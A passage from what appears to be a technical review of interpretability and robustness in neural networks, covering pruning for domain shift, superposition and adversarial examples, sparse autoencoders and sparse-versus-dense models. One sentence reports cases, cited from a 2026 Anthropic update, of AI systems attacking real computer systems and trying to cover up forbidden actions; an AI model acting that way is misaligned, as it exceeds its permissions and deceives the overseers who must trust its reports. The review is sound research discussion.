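2. The first pair agrees and the other two pairs disagree, so the products are 1, −1 and −1. Their sum is −1, which makes the score 1/3. If all three domains had agreed, the score would have been −1. These are the only possible values with three domains, unless a gradient is exactly zero.
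3. Each new score moves the average S̄ᵢ by 8% of the distance towards it. This prevents one unusual batch of images from deciding the outcome.
4. Suppose aᵢ is 0.5. With a neutral score of zero, the probability of keeping the weight is 62%. With α = 2, the value used for the dataset PACS, a lasting disagreement lowers the probability to 46%, while lasting agreement would raise it to 92%.
5. At the end, the method removes every weight whose probability is below 50%. If aᵢ stayed at 0.5 and S̄ᵢ started at zero, the weight would fall below this line after 17 disagreements in a row.

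In practice aᵢ also changes. It rises if the network performs better with the weight than without it, and the second term lowers it while too many weights remain.

The score may not be very informative for a network that has just finished training. At a minimum of the average loss, the domains' gradients add up to zero, so they cannot all have the same sign. They can agree when the network is not exactly at a minimum, for instance after pruning. This might partly explain why, in Sazdar and colleagues' tests, the method did equally well without the score at low sparsity and needed it only at high sparsity. Their own explanation is that light pruning removes only clearly unnecessary weights, however they are chosen.

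### How much to prune

Sazdar and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 on five DomainBed datasets. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in four places. The table shows percentage accuracy on the domain left out of training. For the last row, they chose the sparsity separately for each test domain, using held-back data from the training domains.

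| Weights removed | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.7 | 54.2 | 43.6 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 85.8 | 77.2 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 87.8 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 43.9 | 65.9 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 75.1 | 65.9 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 63.8 |
| 80% | 86.0 | 72.8 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 62.2 |
| Chosen on training domains | 87.0 | 73.6 | 64.2 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 63.2 |

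The paper describes 40–60% sparsity as the best range and says that networks in it consistently beat dense ones. Its results do not support this. At 40%, the sparse networks beat the dense ones on three datasets and by 0.2 points on average, but at 60% they beat them only on PACS. The disagreement score mattered only at high sparsity, where average accuracy was below the dense network's. The small average gain at 20–40% therefore probably comes from learning a mask at all, not from the score. Learning the mask took up to 100,000 further training steps, so a dense network given the same extra training would be a useful comparison.

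The last row is closest to DomainBed's standard and averages 2.5 points below the dense network. Accuracy on the training domains stayed nearly perfect as pruning continued, so held-back data from those domains showed little sign that the networks were getting worse on new ones. The rule selected average sparsity levels of 63–79%, well above the levels that worked best in the test. A designer could fix the sparsity at 40% in advance, but would be relying on test results like these to choose that level.

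Dense baselines differ between papers by as much as most of the reported gains. On these five datasets, ordinary training averaged 63.8% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments under the first selection rule and 65.7% in Sazdar and colleagues' experiments. EVIL averaged 65.2% on the same datasets, slightly below the second baseline.

The same problem affects Sazdar and colleagues' results with CORAL, a method that makes features similarly distributed across domains. Pruning 60% of a CORAL network raised its accuracy on OfficeHome from 65.4% to 68.7%, but the published result for unpruned CORAL is already 68.6%. With MIRO, a method that keeps features close to those of the pretrained network, pruning 60% raised accuracy by 1.3 points on PACS and lowered it by 1.7 points on OfficeHome.

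The largest gains were against adversarial perturbations. Under a moderate attack on unseen PACS domains, a network with 80% of its weights removed was 46.2% accurate, compared with 24.4% for the dense one. The attack searched for a harmful change for only ten steps, so a stronger search might narrow the gap. At the largest perturbation size, each network classified only about 4% of images correctly.

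### What do the kept weights do?

Most of these studies measure how a mask affects accuracy and examine the remaining network only briefly. Sazdar and colleagues call their models "highly interpretable", but their evidence is a histogram of the numbers that determine each weight's probability of being kept. The histogram shows that most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but not what any unit detects or how the remaining weights work together.

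Huang and colleagues found that in networks from MRM and sparse IRM, the gradients of kept weights varied between domains almost as much as those of removed weights. In EVIL's networks, the gradients of kept weights varied much less. They also found that EVIL reached solutions where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Both results concern sensitivity, and neither identifies the features the network relies on.

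For a more direct check, Zhou and colleagues trained a small second network to predict a digit's colour from the features that the first network had learned. Its predictions were 89.2% accurate for dense IRM, 83.4% for MRM and 50.0% for sparse IRM. Random guessing would score 50%, so sparse IRM seems to have removed the colour entirely. Changing a digit's colour also had little effect on its features. This is good evidence that one known shortcut is gone, but a network can contain a shortcut's information without relying on it much. MRM's features still contained colour information, yet its accuracy on the digits was only about four points lower than sparse IRM's.

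Masks can also help researchers inspect an ordinary network. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) used learned masks to identify the weights an image classifier needs for a particular function. Some weights served only one class, and removing them made the network much worse at that class. Given data in which the shortcut and the label disagree, the same approach could test whether a network relies on a shortcut.

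### Modules that compete for the input

A modular network might cope with a new environment by reusing the modules that still apply. In *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, Ashok et al. apply this idea by using a mask to select a subnetwork and adding penalties that favour features the network can reuse across training domains. They report that the subnetwork did better than the full network in preliminary tests on two datasets.

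*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, by Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), divides a network that reads a sequence into modules, each with its own weights and its own memory. At each step:

1. Every module compares the current input with an empty one and uses attention to decide how relevant the real input is.
2. The few modules that give the real input the most attention become active.
3. The active modules update their memories, while the others keep theirs unchanged.
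4. The active modules can also read information from the other modules.

Each module is meant to learn one part of how the world works, so that the other modules remain useful when that part changes. The network did better than standard recurrent networks when the test differed from training in specific ways, such as a longer delay before it had to repeat a sequence, or higher-resolution images of digits. These are changes in length and scale, so they do not test whether the modules avoid shortcuts.

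Competition does not guarantee that each module learns a separate part. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), using artificial data generated by a known set of rules. They compared ordinary networks, modular networks that had to learn which module to use, and modular networks that were given a label for the rule behind each example. The last kind did best, so the right division of labour helps. Networks that had to learn the division usually failed to find it. Some of their modules handled several rules, and others were hardly used. This agrees with the evidence that experts in language models rarely have a single function, but here the researchers knew the correct division and could measure how far each network was from it.

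Li, Shen and colleagues applied mixtures of experts to domain shift in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022). They replaced some of the MLPs in a vision transformer with experts and trained the model in the ordinary way, without a penalty for differences between domains. It did better on DomainBed than the same transformer without experts. Comparisons with older methods are less informative, because those methods mostly used ResNet-50, and the transformer was already better on several datasets without experts. The paper also examines which parts of an image the router sent to each expert, which partly corresponded to visual attributes. It is one of the few studies to examine specialisation and accuracy under domain shift in the same model.

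Bae, Kim and Chang combined competing modules with IRM and tested the method on Colored MNIST and two sets of medical images, where they note that IRM can do worse than ordinary training. Each module produces its own features, and attention selects the modules whose features best match the input. To prevent a few modules from dominating, the method sets the scores of unselected modules to zero instead of switching those modules off. For example, if two of four modules are selected with scores of 2 and 1, they receive weights of 61% and 22%, and the other two receive 8% each. This keeps every module learning, but a module that has learned a shortcut can still influence the answer even when it isn't selected.

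## Do interpretability and robustness come together?

Interpretability and robustness sometimes occur together, but the evidence that one causes the other mostly concerns adversarial perturbations in very small networks. In ordinary networks, training against such perturbations seems to make features easier to recognise. Clear features help against shortcuts mainly because people can use them to find the shortcuts and remove them.

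### Do clearer features make a classifier more robust?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared monosemantic features with polysemantic ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks without labels to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. In one method for making the features more monosemantic, they applied a ReLU to them during this training, so that each feature was active on few images, mostly from a single class. In the other, they left the network unchanged and fit a sparse autoencoder to its features.

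Finally, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Training with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

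Training with wrong labels tests whether a classifier fits errors in its training data. To test how it copes with changed inputs, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on correct labels and tested it on noisy images, sketches and images with altered textures. The clearer features did better here too, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise.

These gains probably come from how the features arrange the images, rather than from each unit having a single meaning. Rotating the features could make every unit mix several concepts, but a linear classifier trained on them by plain gradient descent from zero weights would still make exactly the same predictions. Sparse features may help because they keep the classes further apart.

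Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem, which concerns two features, x₁ and x₂, and a label that records whether x₁ is larger. A monosemantic unit stores x₁ and a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a unit separates the two classes by

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the unit's averages in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ its standard deviations. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for the monosemantic unit and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it is 2.10 and 2.09, and the monosemantic unit stays ahead at higher noise rates.

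However, J depends on the unit's scale. Halving all the values of x₁ − x₂ doubles its J to about 4.2 and reverses the result, even though the unit separates the classes exactly as well as before. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect monosemantic units to be more robust.

Zhang and colleagues also used ReLUs when fine-tuning whole networks. With 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images, this lowered accuracy on the training images but raised it on new ones by 3.9 percentage points. In the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat, they added ReLUs to the small matrices that fine-tuning adjusts. An automated judge scored the harmfulness of the model's answers at 4.8 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews raised the score to 7.9 with the usual method and lowered it to 3.5 with ReLUs. Fine-tuning on general instructions led to almost the same score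 with both methods (6.1 and 6.0).

The ReLUs allow fine-tuning only to add to a layer's output, so they may help simply by limiting how much the model can change. Zhang and colleagues measured how sparse these changes were but did not check whether the units had clear meanings.

### How superposition can help an attacker

Superposition gives a more specific reason to expect a link. Suppose a feature's arrow overlaps with those of 400 other features by 0.1 or −0.1 each. Ordinary inputs activate only a few of these features, so the interference stays small. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.02 can choose the sign of each change so that all the errors add up. This moves the first feature's reading by 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8, while changing that feature directly would move it by only 0.02.

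Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models' vulnerability to adversarial examples closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to apply this finding to real networks because other theories also explain adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other. They trained 30 toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how rare the features were. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing rarity also changes the inputs under attack, so this test does not isolate the effect of superposition. To test the reverse, they trained networks on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks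 had less superposition than ordinary ones trained on equally rare features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly, by changing the number of dimensions. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recalculate the correct label after every attack. They proved that the most efficient attack from class A to class B changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

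wᵢ · (w_B − w_A)

where wᵢ is the arrow for class i. For example, suppose four classes share two dimensions, with A opposite C and B opposite D. The network's score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. The attack moves all four amounts:

| | A | B | C | D | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
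| Before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Class A still has the most evidence, but the network now chooses B. If every class had its own dimension, the network would choose B only when B had the most evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their networks as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried.

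Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer before the final decision in vision transformers trained on photographs. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class vectors predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so interference cannot be the only weakness. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

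Regularisation can also create this kind of interference by making a network's features overlap more, even as it simplifies the network in one sense. In a vision transformer without a narrow layer, making the penalty on squared weights 20 times stronger reduced the main directions of variation in the activations from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

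Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reproduced the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reproduce, whether or not features share units.

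Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can change superposition in either direction. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activation. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% and the others 1% each, F is only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

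Adversarial training raised F up to twofold in small image classifiers with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in those with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the later ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and otherwise forces it to drop some.

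This could be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's result, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a ResNet-18 with less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's 10 classes do. But it contradicts the idea that networks become robust only by reducing superposition. However, F also rises when a network spreads its activation more evenly over the same features, so a higher F doesn't necessarily mean more interference.

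A later toy experiment in Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes. The paper builds on the theory that networks use some patterns that predict the label but are too weak to survive an attack. The experiment used 30 strong features, with a maximum value of 6, and 70 weak ones, with a maximum value of 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. But the setup largely guarantees this result. The attacker could change the input by a tenth of its average length, which is several times the largest value of a weak feature, so a network would have little reason to store features that the attacker could easily erase.

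### Are the features of robust networks easier to recognise?

The best-known evidence that robustness makes features clearer comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compares the features in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 classifiers trained with and without adversarial training.

In one test, researchers gradually changed an image's pixels until its features matched those of a second image. The result still looked like the first image when they used the ordinary network, but it resembled the second when they used the robust one, even if the second image belonged to a class the network had never seen. Images with similar features therefore had similar content in the robust network but not in the ordinary one.

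In another test, they changed an image to activate a single unit as strongly as possible. This usually produced meaningless patterns with the ordinary network, but recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs, with the robust one. Each unit in the robust network gave the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that feature, so it was not just an artefact of the search.

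These tests favour robust networks, because searching for pixel changes that strongly affect a unit is a kind of adversarial attack. A unit in an ordinary network might respond clearly to stripes in photographs but even more strongly to a pattern that looks like noise. Engstrom and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not count how many units had a single meaning or test whether the pictures helped people predict the classifier's answers.

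Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training did not always reduce the number of features a network stores, which also complicates the explanation that robust networks are clearer only because they store fewer features. They suggest that the training may instead replace shortcuts with richer features that are closer to human perception, but they did not measure interpretability.

### Removing a shortcut by hand

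Inspection can reveal a fault, as it did with bracket counting and sparse final layers, but someone still has to fix it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could repair a biased classifier by reading its features. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the labels did not show that profession was the intended answer.

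Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the language model's activations into features, and estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answer. If a feature has activation a, the effect of switching it off is roughly −a times the average slope of the output between 0 and a.
2. Read the text that activates each influential feature, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
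3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final linear classifier on the same biased data.

The circuit in Pythia-70M contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these promoted words associated with women. The table shows percentage accuracy for Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

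| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

The repaired classifiers performed nearly as well as those trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data, which Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining requires. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

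Clear features seem to have mattered. Marks and colleagues found that people rated the autoencoder features as much more interpretable than neurons. Switching off neurons instead of features raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons, and it lowered Gemma's to 5.6%. The neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped to identify the profession.

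The test was easier than many real repairs would be, because the researchers themselves judged the features and knew which shortcut they had built into the data. Someone inspecting a medical classifier might not recognise a feature that detects a particular hospital's scanner.

Later tests chose features without human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to identify features that people could interpret, and the repair still improved biased classifiers based on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with an autoencoder specialised for the task, compared with 76.0% for a general one. It chose features using balanced data, but the 76.0% is identical to the result Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so the comparison may mix two ways of choosing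 features.

Removing one feature may have little effect on a network's prediction if that prediction depends on many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that switching off any one of eight selected features in an aircraft classifier never changed the predicted class.

Another approach keeps only the parts of a circuit that remain when the data used to find it change slightly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found this way on ImageNet were 94% accurate on a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 7% for the full network. These circuits seem to leave out many shortcuts. But the comparison could be misleading, since a circuit extracted for one class may do well on that class's images simply by favouring its label.

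### Cause or common cause?

For adversarial perturbations, the evidence linking interpretability and robustness comes from interventions in both directions, but researchers have controlled superposition directly only in toy models and in networks with an artificially narrow layer. In ordinary networks, they have changed the training and observed the features, so adversarial training could make a network robust and its features recognisable without either causing the other. Bereska and colleagues propose testing this more directly by limiting superposition through the network's architecture and then measuring robustness.

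Zhang and colleagues studied robustness to noise and new domains by changing the training method or the features, but these interventions changed sparsity and clarity together. Their results therefore support the methods but not the claim that clarity causes robustness. Other properties can also share a cause. For example, large learning rates made networks both easier to prune and less reliant on shortcuts.

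Marks and colleagues greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on gender as a shortcut by removing autoencoder features. Fitting the autoencoders alone did not make the classifier less biased, and to choose which features to remove, the researchers had to know that gender should not affect the answer.

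## Is it better to constrain a network or to explain an ordinary one?

Constraining a network is better when it reduces accuracy only slightly, as is often the case for small models and final decision layers. For large language models, explaining an ordinary network is currently more practical because training with sparse weights takes far too much compute. Recent evidence that neurons in ordinary networks are mostly interpretable weakens one reason for constraining a network, but a person would still have to follow just as many neurons and connections.

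### The case for building an interpretable model

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for constraining models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A black box is a model that people cannot follow, and an explanation of one is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and its users generally can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with a network on 90% of inputs misdescribes it on the other 10%, and even where the two agree, they may use different features.

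Rudin also argues that designers rarely have to choose between accuracy and simplicity. If L* is the lowest achievable loss, the "Rashomon set" contains every model f with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

for some small margin ε. Limited data can rarely single out one best model, so this set is often large, and a large set probably contains a model that people can follow. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. Three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately.

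Some of the constrained image models support this argument. Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer lost less than two percentage points on ImageNet, and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck lost nothing on X-rays. But Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age. With pixels or text, a model first has to construct its own features. The argument also doesn't account for the compute needed to find the simple model. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models can match the loss of dense ones, so accurate models with few connections exist, but training them takes an extremely large amount of compute.

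### Why sparse weights waste hardware

Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a similar dense model, both to train and to use. Much of that compute probably goes into multiplying by zero.

Graphics processors get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered evenly, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 of them. Almost no block is empty, so the chip has to load and multiply all 32,768 numbers in nearly every block, even though most are zeros.

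The chip's general-purpose cores can handle weights one at a time, but they are about sixteen times slower. On arithmetic alone, they should be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because collecting scattered weights from memory also takes time. Between 1% and 50%, they got some improvement from a feature of recent chips that skips zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two zeros. This can at most double the speed, and the gain was generally smaller.

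Training is even harder to speed up. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications of about equal size, which compute its output, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights. Sparse weights can shrink the first two, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The algorithm needs the weight gradient to decide which missing connections should return. RigL reduces this computation by checking the missing connections only occasionally, and Gao and colleagues suggest something similar.

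The training method has two other drawbacks. The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and discarding most of these averages made training worse. The models also start dense, so a much larger sparse model would have to begin training as an even larger dense one.

Gao and colleagues think further research could solve many of these problems, but they see a more basic limit in the hardware. A chip designed for scattered weights would need wiring to carry any weight to the right arithmetic unit, and that would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. They conclude that sparse models of this kind cannot become as efficient as dense ones, and that training an interpretable frontier model from scratch with this method is infeasible.

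### The case for explaining the model in use

The models people use are dense, and a sparse model with the same average loss may not share their faults. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such a case need to know what that particular model represented when it acted, which they can't learn from a more interpretable sparse model.

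One reply to Rudin's first argument is that an explanation can be useful even if it is wrong in places, as long as researchers can test it on the network itself. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders described their language model imperfectly, but removing the gender features found with them still made the classifier much less biased.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Both changes favour methods that work on existing models, even if the explanations are incomplete.

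### How sparse autoencoders work

The best-known tool for explaining a trained network is the sparse autoencoder. Its basic version works as follows:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer.
2. Convert x into feature activations aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · x + bᵢ), with many more features than x has dimensions.
3. Rebuild the original as x̂ = c + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 for feature i and c is a constant.
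4. Adjust u, v, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards using few features.
5. Describe each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly.

In the earlier example of three rare features that share two units, the layer's state lies on one of three lines whenever only one feature is present. An autoencoder with three features of its own can learn the directions of these lines and so separate the original three features.

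The autoencoder never rebuilds the network's activations exactly. If a feature is present at strength 1 and the autoencoder gives it the activation a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest features, but they drop some features when an input has more than that number. Either way, the part left out may contain what the researcher is looking for.

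The features an autoencoder finds also depend on settings such as the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas and full stops. Barez and colleagues list this splitting among the known faults, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and absorption. Absorption occurs when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose "begins with S" and "is a snake" are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Representing the word "snake" with both features incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same state with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors leaving the "begins with S" feature inactive on "snake", and someone who reads that feature's description would wrongly expect it to activate.

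Dictionaries can also differ by chance, as Borobia and colleagues found when they trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starts. The Rashomon argument applies to explanations too, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Autoencoders can also find meaningful-looking features in networks with random weights, so such features don't prove that a network has learned anything.

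Connecting the features into circuits is also difficult. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a feature through all of them can make a circuit too large to follow. They instead train a transcoder, a wider MLP with few active units, to imitate the original MLP. This makes the connections simpler, but the imitation introduces errors.

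### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by using a readable sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the finished dense model and place a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder fᵢ, which maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder gᵢ, which maps it back. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels, and the sparse model's weights show how these channels interact.

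Let xᵢ be the dense model's state at point i, zᵢ the sparse model's state there, and y the dense model's final prediction. Dᵢ and Sᵢ stand for the rest of the dense and the sparse model after that point. Besides the sparse model's ordinary loss on text, training minimises three terms:

- **Translation:** Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(xᵢ), zᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(zᵢ), xᵢ)]
- **Dense to sparse:** Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(xᵢ)))
- **Sparse to dense:** Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(zᵢ)))

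NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the dense model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two possible closing marks, and a hybrid assigns them 80% and 20%, KL is about 0.04.

The first term makes the translations accurate on average, but a small error could still change the prediction. The other two terms directly penalise errors that do. Each is computed by running the text through one model up to point i, translating the state, and running the rest of the other model from there. A four-layer model has eight such points, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to combine sparse and dense parts, but training covers only those that switch models once.

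To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. At each token t, they added

s(c′ₜ − cₜ)g

to the dense model's activations. Here cₜ is the channel's activation on the actual text, c′ₜ is its activation on a contrasting text, g is the decoder's arrow for the channel, and s sets the strength from 0 to 1.

The first experiment used a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. When the text contained a double opening mark, moving the channel towards its value for a single one steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. The second experiment used a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. On a line ending in "return True", moving the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though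 the effect was weaker.

These results suggest that the channels correspond to directions that influence the dense model. The dense model could still compute those directions differently, because training explicitly rewarded translations that had the right effect on its output. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models predict many of the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This overlap is also compatible with different mechanisms.

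Sparse training still takes extra compute when bridges are used. To limit this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases where a model deceives or refuses a request. Such a model would explain fewer behaviors, but they would be those of a network that people use.

### Are ordinary neurons already clear?

Sparse autoencoders and many structural constraints share the premise that neurons in an ordinary network mix unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small language model studied there scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

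Cammarata attributes such results to weak tools and older models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata explains most apparent mixing as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its function to related cases. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

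Cammarata also trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. However, allowing a concept to grow by association makes it easier to count two concepts as one.

Tigges and colleagues studied how neurons interact with other parts of a language model and found that most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were among the highest or lowest 3%, and these strong activations were also the easiest to describe. Using the descriptions, the researchers could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token dataset.

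Shone and Dunlap's measure depends less on deciding whether two inputs are related. An active neuron adds aw to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed vector. They judged each neuron by how w affects the model's output. By this measure, mixing is rare, and even the neuron for "John" counts as clear, although its inputs are unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap read w with the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes inside the model affect later results and averages these effects over many positions in the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, so the readings can be imperfect. But Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually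 required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

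### What clear neurons would mean for structural constraints

If these findings hold, there is less reason to accept a less capable network just to separate concepts, or to fit an autoencoder. Good architecture would still matter, as it did for Cammarata's image model.

Weight sparsity is still useful when neurons are easy to interpret. In a dense model with 5,000 residual channels, each neuron has at least 10,000 weights, one from and one to every channel. A reader can know what the neuron detects without knowing which of these weights matter. Tracing only the important ones may be enough to explain a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. But tracing finds one circuit at a time, whereas sparse weights limit the possible connections for every task.

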